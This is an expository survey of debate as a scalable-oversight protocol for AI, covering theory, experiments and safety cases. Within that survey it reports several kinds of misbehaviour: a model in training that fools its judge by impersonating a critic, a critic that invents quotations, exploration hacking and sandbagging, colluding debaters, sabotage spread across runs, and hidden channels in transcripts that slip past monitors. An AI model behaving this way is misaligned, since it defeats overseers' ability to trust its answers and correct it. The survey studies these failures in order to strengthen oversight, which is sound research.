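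If this worked for a whole training set, people could draw on all that data when judging an answer. The guide might be far too long for one person to read, but debaters could cite the relevant parts.

But the guide has to express everything the network could have learned, and even recognising a dog's breed is hard to teach in words alone. The guide could instead include a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but someone would then have to check that a part labelled "husky" does not actually detect snow. People are also poor at judging how plausible a long list of scientific claims is. *Notes on learning the prior* treats the idea as instructive but not as a complete proposal. It remains a research direction for checking a powerful AI's intuitions, with none of the guarantees that debate has for computation.

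### What debaters have to learn

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes more from learning than from computational power. If ordinary or quantum computers can efficiently simulate any physical machine, an AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP, let alone the hardest problems in PSPACE. When an AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

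This is a good reason not to expect AI systems with the unlimited computing power that the early debate theorems assume. The argument assumes that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, which nobody has proved. It also has little bearing on ordinary differences in speed. A computer can do in a second what would take a person a lifetime, and debate with a written-out argument saves human time on that sort of work.

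If the advantage is learned, how debaters learn matters too. Most debate theorems assume players who already know how the judge will rule. In the model of Lechner and colleagues, the debaters know only a range of rules the judge might follow. For each question in a series, one debater, Alice, proposes an answer, the two argue, and the judge gives a verdict, but nobody reveals the right answer. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how many wrong answers Alice proposes over the whole series.

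If Bob prepares only for the worst possible opponent, all his strategies are equally good, because an Alice with irrefutable arguments beats him whatever he does. He may then let a false answer stand forever. In one example, debaters who prepare this way are wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. If Bob instead minimises regret, where regret counts only the debates he lost but could have won, the debaters make at most 1.5 mistakes in total on average.

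Even with this better objective, opposed debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed. In another example, the debaters know that the answer to every question but one is "no". To defend a "no", Alice must choose between two arguments without knowing which is right, so she loses half of these debates against a good Bob. The debaters don't know the answer to the remaining question, but the judge always decides it correctly. Cooperating debaters learn the answer from the first verdict and make at most one mistake. An opposed Alice could keep guessing each time the question came up and lose half the time. That is no worse than her results on the other questions, so her strategy is optimal by the worst-case standard even though she never learns.

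An Alice who remembered the verdict would meet the same standard, so the example shows that competition allows this failure but doesn't show that competition causes it. Relying on cooperation is also a problem for oversight, because the cooperating debaters in the theorem are algorithms designed to find the truth. An overseer who could assume that of two AI systems would hardly need a debate, and real AI systems might cooperate in lying instead.

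Wrong verdicts can do disproportionate damage. Suppose all questions have the same unknown answer, and for each question, three of the four possible debates lead a faultless judge to that answer while the fourth misleads the judge. Cooperating debaters can average out the misleading debates, so their expected number of mistakes stays below nine however long they continue. Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the debates. A verdict is then right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so it carries no information. Over 3k debates, about k misjudgements cause about 1.5k mistakes.

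The general result depends on d, the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters can be forced to make when the judge is faultless. For every d there are problems in which k wrong verdicts force on the order of d·k mistakes, and a randomised strategy never makes more than 16dk on average. An ordinary learner who sees correct labels except for k wrong ones makes about k + √(kd) + d mistakes, up to constant factors on the last two terms. With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates, the ordinary learner makes about 142 mistakes and the debaters make on the order of 1,000. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore produce a system that is wrong about 10% of the time. These are worst cases, and nobody has measured d for a realistic set of human judges.

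### Judges who share a mistake

A majority vote corrects random errors but not shared ones. If a misleading question leads 70% of people to the wrong answer, the majority of 101 raters is right only about 13 times in a million, and adding more raters makes a wrong verdict even more likely.

People make some of the same errors. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which jurors and professional judges were susceptible to hindsight bias, to the way a case was framed, and to anchoring, the influence of a number mentioned earlier. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests that the ideal judge of a debate would start with no opinion and not know which side the untrusted model favours, to limit the effect of existing beliefs. In training, shared errors are worse than random ones because a model can learn to predict them. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty loses under that condition.

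Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same AI judge several times and took a majority vote. On a test with deliberately misleading answers, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have. Variety may not help because different models can make the same kind of error. *OSReward* (2026) found that when judging whether an AI had completed a task on a computer, every family of judges most often erred by accepting unfinished work.

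In 2025 Irving proposed a debate protocol that tolerates some systematic human error. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. One debater, Bob, commits to a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of questions as ones on which he distrusts people. If the debate puts a marked question to people, Bob can replace their answer with one of his choice. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size.

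Bob can't write down a mark for every possible question, so the protocol saves a copy of him and queries it afresh each time to find out whether a question is marked. The judge tests the copy on random questions to make sure it doesn't mark too many. This goes beyond the robust procedures for a single prover, which protect people's answers from misreporting but assume those answers are correct.

It is hard to decide which set of questions ε should refer to. People might be wrong about only 1% of everyday questions, but trained debaters could steer most debates toward those questions. A broad set also gives Bob too much power. In a set of ten million questions about contracts, 1% is 100,000, enough for him to overturn all 80,200 answers about the 400-clause contract and defeat a true claim. Measuring errors over the questions that arise in debates avoids both problems, but those questions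 are unusual, and people may be wrong about them more often.

There is also no direct way to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggested that larger teams with more expertise and time could estimate it in some cases. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, but that would not show that the chosen value was safe.

### Turning knowledge into checks

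An AI can make many gaps in knowledge easier to close by telling the overseer where to look. Galle needed only a position in the sky to find Neptune. An AI that reports a bug can supply an input that crashes the program, and one that says two drugs interact can cite the trial or propose an experiment. The overseer can then check the evidence without having to know what the AI knows.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives such checks a guarantee that allows for human slips. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and a person performs it correctly with probability at least c. The check as performed then passes a false claim with probability at most

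1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once the product of these bounds falls to a chosen level δ. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the AI does.

The number of checks needed depends on how likely each one is to expose an error. A wrong product of two large tables of numbers is easy to catch because multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones reveals the error at least half the time. Five such checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3% at most. But if a conference schedule breaks only one of its 100 requirements, a random check finds the conflict 1% of the time. With c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser would need more than 300 passing checks.

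A second AI can help an overseer choose what to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that on code and logic problems, a critic helped a weaker judge if the critic was better at spotting errors and the judge treated its statements as claims to verify. Debate had no effect when the judge accepted the critic's statements as testimony.

A citation shows only that somebody made a claim, and the claim may be wrong. Some evidence is unavailable, and some questions, such as which of two values matters more, have no agreed test. Intuitions are also harder to check than facts. An overseer can test a drone AI's reading of its LiDAR data by measuring objects within reach. For objects out of reach, the overseer has to assume that the AI reads the data as accurately and reports it as honestly as it did during the test.

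## What experiments show as the capability gap grows

Most early tests of debate created a gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. Newer studies usually show the judge the whole problem but choose a judge who is worse at solving it. All of them used a single critic or free-form debate rather than a protocol with a proved guarantee. In free-form debate, the debaters argue as they like and the judge decides from the transcript. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

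### Hidden stories in 2023 and 2024

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues hired competitive debaters from New York University to argue about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judges had not read the stories, but the debaters could show them verified quotations. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer and the judge can ask questions. The consultant's answer is wrong half the time. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time in either format.

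Michael reports in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges did significantly better with debate. According to the study's abstract on Hugging Face, 52% of judges' errors in consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, had language models debate and used both models and 30 people as judges. The judges again could not see the stories. As the debaters got better at winning, the judges became more accurate. The trend was the opposite with consultancy, although Michael points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A follow-up study with a better-calibrated judge still found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

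Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind team tested a wider range of tasks, with larger and smaller capability gaps between judge and debaters. When judges had access to the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

The hidden-story results are good evidence that opposed debaters can bring useful facts to a judge who lacks them. They do not confirm the theorems, which are about arguments too long for the judge to check. In these experiments, a certified quotation works much like the list of values in the logic puzzle, because the judge can read it quickly and it may settle the question. Given an hour, the judge could have read the story instead. The tasks also left little room for obfuscated arguments, since the debaters could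 reread the story.

### Skill ratings and their slopes

Engels and colleagues created a gap in general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. In each of their oversight games, a model also received one rating as the guard and another as the opponent. They modelled the relationship between general ability g and skill at a game, E, with a line that is flat at both ends:

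- E = E₁ if g is at most g₁,
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂,
- E = E₂ if g is at least g₂.

Below g₁ a model is too weak to play, and above g₂ more ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. The slope α is the gain in skill for each extra point of general ability. The researchers first tried the curve on a simple counting game for which a perfect strategy is known, and the models' results showed all three stages. They then fitted guards and opponents separately in four oversight games:

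| Game | What the guard has to do | Guard's skill as ability rises | Opponent's skill as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
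| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The slopes matter if guards and opponents improve together. Suppose a game is even today, and each extra point of general ability gives the guard 0.2 points of skill and the opponent 1 point. After both have gained 400 points of general ability, the guard is 320 points behind in skill and wins about 14% of the time.

In the backdoor game, though, the steep slope came mostly from programming skill. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

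At this gap, debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. The other success rates are much lower, but a guard who plays at random almost never wins those games. Engels and colleagues did not run a chain of overseers, so they extrapolated all four figures from the fitted lines. Their debaters argued for assigned sides over three rounds. The judge's skill rose with general ability on three sets of questions but stayed mostly flat on a fourth.

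### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people as judges on scientific and technological topics that few of them were likely to know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short turns each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. The debate then covered something more specific, such as American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The debaters were more capable than the judges and probably knew more, but the researchers did not give them a text hidden from the judges.

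Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the right answer, and afterwards 57.6% did. Consultancy did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The nine-point difference between their final scores could therefore easily be due to chance.

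Majority votes by groups of judges were correct 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Of the judges who were at least 75% sure after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same pool. Developers could train only on the confident verdicts, but about a quarter of those would still be wrong.

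A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline to compare debate against. A company would normally ask a model for its best answer, and researchers call this open consultancy. *Confirmation bias* reports an open consultancy experiment on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. Its 106 participants saw answers from GPT-4, which they knew were right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking each one online. The capability gap was in expertise, since participants could look up facts but often could not tell which ones mattered.

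Participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% when the model also gave them guidance on what to research. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would have scored 75%. Participants also became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many had found nothing that contradicted it and took this as support.

The main experiment did not include debate. In an earlier one, people who talked to an older model were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time. This is weak evidence against debate, because one argument per side is much less than a full debate. But it is a good reason to compare every protocol with simply accepting the model's answers. If a future model is right 95% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right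 95% of the time while catching none of its mistakes.

In early 2026, the researchers knew of no public test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. The experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 was not such a test, because its consultant argued for assigned answers.

### Weaker models as judges

Models cost little enough to use as judges that researchers can test many capability gaps. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did not meaningfully help GPT-5-nano judge GPT-5-mini, or Qwen3-4B judge Qwen3-8B, on code and logic problems. Their later study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used more capable models on harder problems. One model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the whole problem, so the gap was in the ability to solve problems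 and check solutions.

The table compares this format with open consultancy. The judge's score averages how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
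| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Debate helped despite a wide gap in solving ability. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic problem in eight but could still make good use of criticism. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

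The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training, where approving a wrong solution rewards a mistake. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and concluded that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of capability. The threshold is tentative because there were so few pairings, but it suggests that the judge may no longer be able to use the help when the capability gap is large enough.

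The study with human judges found a similar pattern when it used models as judges instead. When the judges had no planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two other small models also got worse, though not significantly. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate reduced its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a similar false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. So a judge's response to debate does not depend only on the size of the capability gap.

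### Debate during training

Most of the studies above measured debate between models that had already been trained. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debaters have an incentive to persuade the judge, which may not always serve the truth. A model in training can also learn what its judge misses. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge was given each problem in full and could solve about two thirds of them alone. The model being trained solved slightly fewer than the judge at first, but soon solved more.

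With no critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts matched the truth closely for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer key. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

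Kenton and colleagues then widened the capability gap by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model fooled this judge faster. One round of criticism improved the judge's accuracy, and letting the model reply to the critic raised it almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with one round. This is the best evidence so far that extra rounds of debate can make up for a weaker judge.

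But the debates were often dishonest. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

In a separate test with an answer key, the critic quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. This is a problem for the 2018 hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's task may partly explain the result. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer. Even after the critic had found a real mistake, the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

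Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* approximated training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. In Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, criticism made judges more accurate, but optimising the critic added little.

### Testing a proved protocol at a large gap

The theorems assume that the debaters play well and that the judge decides one small step correctly, so the failures of free-form debate do not refute them. In these experiments the judge had to weigh a whole transcript, and nobody had agreed in advance how the claims in it would determine the answer. A critic who wins with invented quotations is exploiting a mistake by the judge, and the theorems assume the judge does not make such mistakes.

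Researchers could test the assumptions using the debate of Li and colleagues, in which Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose she claims that most of nine laboratories do reliable work. A laboratory counts as reliable if most of its nine papers are sound, and a paper counts as sound if it meets most of nine criteria. Her claim therefore depends on 729 judgements about whether a paper meets a criterion. At five minutes each, experts could settle all of them in about 61 hours, so the researchers would know whether her claim was true. A lay judge would settle only one of these judgements per debate.

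If the limit on sensitivity is 3, Alice must have at least six of the nine answers on her side at every level. With three levels, Bob then exposes a false main claim in at least one debate in 27 (3³), however capable Alice is, so she should lose at least 100 of 2,700 debates about false claims on average. If she lost fewer than 70, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The researchers would then train stronger and stronger versions of Alice while keeping the same judges. According to the theorem, her losses will never fall below that level. But a more capable Alice might learn to lie where lay judges make mistakes, such as on a criterion that sounds simple but takes experience to apply. If so, her losses would fall as the gap grew, and the experts' answers would show which judgements had failed. Running the same number of debates about true claims would show how often honest arguments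 lose.

Varying one kind of gap at a time would also help. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* does this by varying model size separately from the judge's knowledge of some invented material. In the laboratory experiment, researchers could give judges less time, withhold a paper's data or choose criteria that depend more on experience. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* recommends training the judge on the exact quantity the protocol should produce, which here is whether one paper meets one criterion. Open consultancy and simple deference should be the baselines.

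Majority votes like these are fairly stable, so the experiment would not test long, fragile arguments in which nobody can find the flaw. It could be adapted to prover–estimator debate, but then Bob would have to learn to estimate probabilities, which Guan and Hou's small models barely managed. Comparing Bob's estimates with the experts' 729 answers would show whether a failure came from his poor training or from the judges.

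## What the guarantees assume about the AI systems

In the proposed debate about nine laboratories, Bob has at least a 1 in 27 chance of exposing a false claim, however much more capable Alice is than the judge. This guarantee holds only if Bob picks his challenges with the odds the protocol prescribes. If he wanted Alice to win, he could challenge one of her true answers every time, and she would never lose.

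### Ability, motive and collusion

*How to Avoid Debate* lists three requirements for debate between two AI models: the models must have equal abilities, they must have a proper incentive to debate, and one of them must be truthful. Not every protocol needs all three. The table shows what each protocol needs to reject false claims.

| Protocol | What the challenger must be able to do | If the AI systems collude | Sound against an unlimited prover? |
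|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | There is no challenger | No effect | Yes |
| Debate that halves a computation | Match Alice's ability | Fails | Only if Bob is unlimited too |
| Debate with a written-out argument | Repeat the procedure and predict people's answers | Fails | Yes |
| Prover–estimator debate | Consult Alice's strategy and know what she knows | Fails | Yes, on average over questions |
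| Debate with a limit on sensitivity | Calculate the odds for each challenge | Fails, unless a program plays Bob | Yes |
| Single prover with checksums | There is no challenger | No effect | Yes |
| Single prover with rewinding | There is no challenger | Fails if another copy passes on the verifier's requests | Yes |
| Single prover with fingerprints | There is no challenger | No effect | No |

The debate theorems show that honest play is rewarded, and developers rely on the zero-sum reward to make the debaters play honestly. But if one network plays both sides, its two rewards always add up to zero, so the network loses nothing when one side, Bob, deliberately loses a debate. The main protection is that training reinforces whatever wins Bob more debates, but this works only if he sometimes tries the winning objection.

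Collusion is more damaging when raters disagree and the debaters draw random numbers together, because if both cheat, they can choose the result of every draw in the transcript.

If sensitivity is limited, the overseer may not need an AI to play Bob. For a majority vote over nine answers, a few lines of code can calculate the sensitivity and pick a challenge. The guarantee stays the same because it never depended on Bob knowing which answers were false. An AI that did know could catch Alice more often, so an overseer might use the program in some debates and the AI in others.

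### Hard problems and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The fingerprint protocols fail if the prover can find two lists with the same fingerprint, because it could then commit to both and reveal whichever entry passes the check. With a good 256-bit fingerprint, finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is out of reach for any computer, but the prover might find a faster method that people have missed.

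Anthropic reported that Claude, which had already found errors in how programmers implement encryption, can also find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. One target was HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security, so a forgery that was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps, for example, would take about 2⁶⁴. The attack used well-known tools, and longer keys could in theory restore the lost security.

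Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes, which include signatures, than against ordinary ciphers, whose designs are deliberately messy. Common fingerprint functions resemble those ciphers, so the protocol that uses signed answers is probably more vulnerable to AI attacks than the ones that use fingerprints.

In October 2026 AI refuted a much broader assumption. The logic puzzle with three variables in each clue is an instance of 3-SAT, perhaps the most studied problem in NP. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no method solves every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables in

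O(2^(εn)) steps.

If ε were 0.1, for example, every 100 extra variables would multiply the work in the worst case by about 1,000. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refute this by solving every such puzzle in

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) steps.

For any ε, however small, this exponent falls below εn once n is large enough. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of only 18 pages, and that they used ChatGPT extensively to produce it.

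The new algorithm is faster only on puzzles far larger than any real one. Leaving constants aside, its exponent is the old one multiplied by log log n / √(log n). With logarithms to base 2, that factor is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. The constants push the threshold much higher. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, even after several improvements, Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods on general puzzles only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

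Further tuning won't close this gap. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can help on general puzzles with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every possibility on puzzles with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. So neither algorithm makes the puzzle with 100 variables any easier.

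Much of the theory also still holds after the refutation. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, so P versus NP remains open. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to a weaker hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It holds that for every ε > 0, no method solves all puzzles of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps. The new algorithms are consistent with this. Under it, researchers can rule out exponents such as n^0.99, whereas ETH let them rule out any exponent that grows more slowly than n.

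For oversight, the refutation changes very little:

- IP = PSPACE and the debate theorems for PSPACE and NEXP never assumed that any problem was hard.
- The protocols with checksums and rewinding have statistical soundness, so a faster puzzle solver doesn't help a dishonest prover.
- The lower bounds of Li and colleagues and of Barbara and colleagues count questions to an oracle, which no amount of computing can replace.
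- Fingerprints are affected only in principle. The search for two matching lists can be written as a 3-SAT puzzle, but one far too small for the new algorithms to speed up.

Still, computer scientists had derived hundreds of results from ETH over 27 years before two AI companies published refutations within about a day of each other. An overseer who relies on computational soundness assumes that the prover won't find a shortcut that every expert has missed. That assumption now looks less safe for systems far more capable than people.

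Hard problems can also help a dishonest debater. Alice's argument that no interval contains a factor of the 617-digit number works only because neither debater can factor it. If an AI discovered a fast way to factor such numbers, Bob could name the interval that contains a factor every time. Mathematical progress by AI may therefore weaken cryptographic protocols but also stop some obfuscated arguments from working.

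### From a correct verdict to a safe system

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues (2025), connects debate to the safety of an imagined AI research agent inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours, does one to two weeks' worth of human work and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked data or a deliberately misleading experiment. The argument that the agent is safe makes four claims:

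1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε, because debates continue to judge every action and the company keeps retraining the agent on the results.
4. In this setting, errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

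The second claim is that an agent that plays the debate game well will be honest, which Buhl and colleagues define as giving correct answers. This requires a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive process that explores every argument and consults human judgement at the end of each one, and evidence that the exhaustive process finds the truth. An AI model would stand in for the human judges, and it might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

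The claim about training is probably the weakest part. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model tries. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would expose Alice's lie but never raises it. He loses, training has no success to reward, and his results level off just as they would if he had nothing left to learn. Buhl and colleagues use the term "exploration hacking" for cases where a model avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Alice might likewise never try the honest arguments that would earn her more reward.

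This can also happen without any intent. If an honest argument wins only once Alice can carry out every step, her early attempts may lose to a polished lie, and training may settle on the lie. In experiments, some AI models have deliberately withheld effort on tests when a high score would have had unwanted consequences, such as the removal of a skill.

One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward falls, he had been missing winning objections. If it doesn't, this is some evidence that both were playing well, but if Bob was withholding an objection, he might continue to do so. Another is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and estimate how much reward further exploration should find. This gives only a lower bound, which would be very low if the trusted model were much weaker. The capability gap therefore weakens the evidence about training, even when the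 theorem about the judge allows any gap.

Buhl and colleagues expect new methods for looking inside the network to be necessary, and call the lack of exploration guarantees "a major gap". They are still optimistic because a developer would only have to show that a model isn't giving up reward, which is a clearer task than defining and detecting scheming.

The last claim depends on how many bad actions a disaster takes. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If bad actions occurred independently, a run would contain ten on average and reach 30 less than once in a million runs. But an agent that takes 30 bad actions in one run out of three, and none in the others, also averages 1%. Resetting the datacentre keeps runs from building on one another, but the agent could choose its bad runs at random, without memory of earlier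 ones. The company would need to limit the bad actions in each run, not only the average.

Buhl and colleagues add another check on the finished paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate.

If a single bad action could be catastrophic, retraining afterwards comes too late, and the last two claims fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates over candidate actions before the agent carries one out, which would only partly solve the problem. They accept that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, even for their low-stakes setting.

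### Honest debaters with other aims

The checker checks, for example, whether the paper contains untrue claims, but a paper can pass that check and still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how debaters can pursue a second aim while winning honestly.

Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. She also wants the judge to believe that its owner neglected maintenance, which is not part of the question. She can present true evidence that points to missed repairs instead of equally true evidence about heavy traffic, and Bob will have no false statement to challenge.

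In the formal version, Φ measures success at the task, such as winning the debate, and Ψ measures the hidden aim. Alice picks a strategy that maximises the expected value of

Φ + λΨ, provided that the expected value of Φ is at least γ.

Here λ is how much she values the hidden aim and γ is the standard her overseer accepts. If many strategies win equally often, even a tiny λ determines which one she uses.

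Holland and colleagues apply this to the written-out debate in which Alice states a probability for each step because raters may disagree. She can reveal the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question by raising all her probabilities by Δ for "yes" and lowering them by Δ for "no". If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150 times the Lipschitz constant K, her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the procedure's own chance of accepting the claim. With K = 1, she can shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points.

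The shift slightly biases the yes-or-no outcomes in the transcript. Detecting that a coin favours heads by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses. The information in a transcript of T steps therefore grows with Δ²T, until the transcript reveals much of the secret. In this example, that takes about six million steps, up to a constant factor.

No human judge would notice such a bias, so the theorem doesn't show that Alice could change anyone's mind this way. But another AI that knew the code could read it. If a company kept debate transcripts and later showed them to other copies of the model, the transcripts might carry messages between runs that the safety case assumes are isolated.

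A simpler channel exists whenever a question has several right answers. In one of the paper's examples, a program must find any marked entry in a list. It can look slightly more often in one half of the list to signal "yes" and in the other half to signal "no". Every entry it returns is correct, but its choice of entry still gives some evidence of which signal it is sending.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent bias in Alice's figures over the last W steps, even if no single figure is far enough off to challenge. Random errors largely cancel in an average, so a bias of 1/(d√W) becomes detectable. Alice wins at most one debate in 150 if her bias is at least that large, but she still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true and she reports without bias.

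W has to be at least 256 to catch the small shifts that the old rule let through, so the judge has to check a window of at least 256 steps in the transcript instead of a single step. With K = 1, one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers. If every step took as many, a 256-step window would take about five billion.

Alice could also alternate between raising and lowering her probabilities, so that her average lean is zero but the pattern still carries the message. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy limits only the strategy they studied and doesn't make transcripts confidential. Rewarding Alice for accuracy isn't enough either, because she may value the hidden aim more than the reward. Holland and colleagues also suggest restricting access to transcripts, shortening debates or changing how precisely debaters state probabilities, each of which could affect whether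 the verdict is right.

Buhl and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem in 2025. They expected debates over the agent's individual actions to catch some misleading work, and were developing "unexploitable search" to address errors that are harmless one by one but harmful together.

An overseer could also give Alice less choice, for example by asking for the first marked entry instead of any marked entry. But to check that answer, the judge has to confirm that no earlier entry is marked, which is much harder than looking at a single entry.
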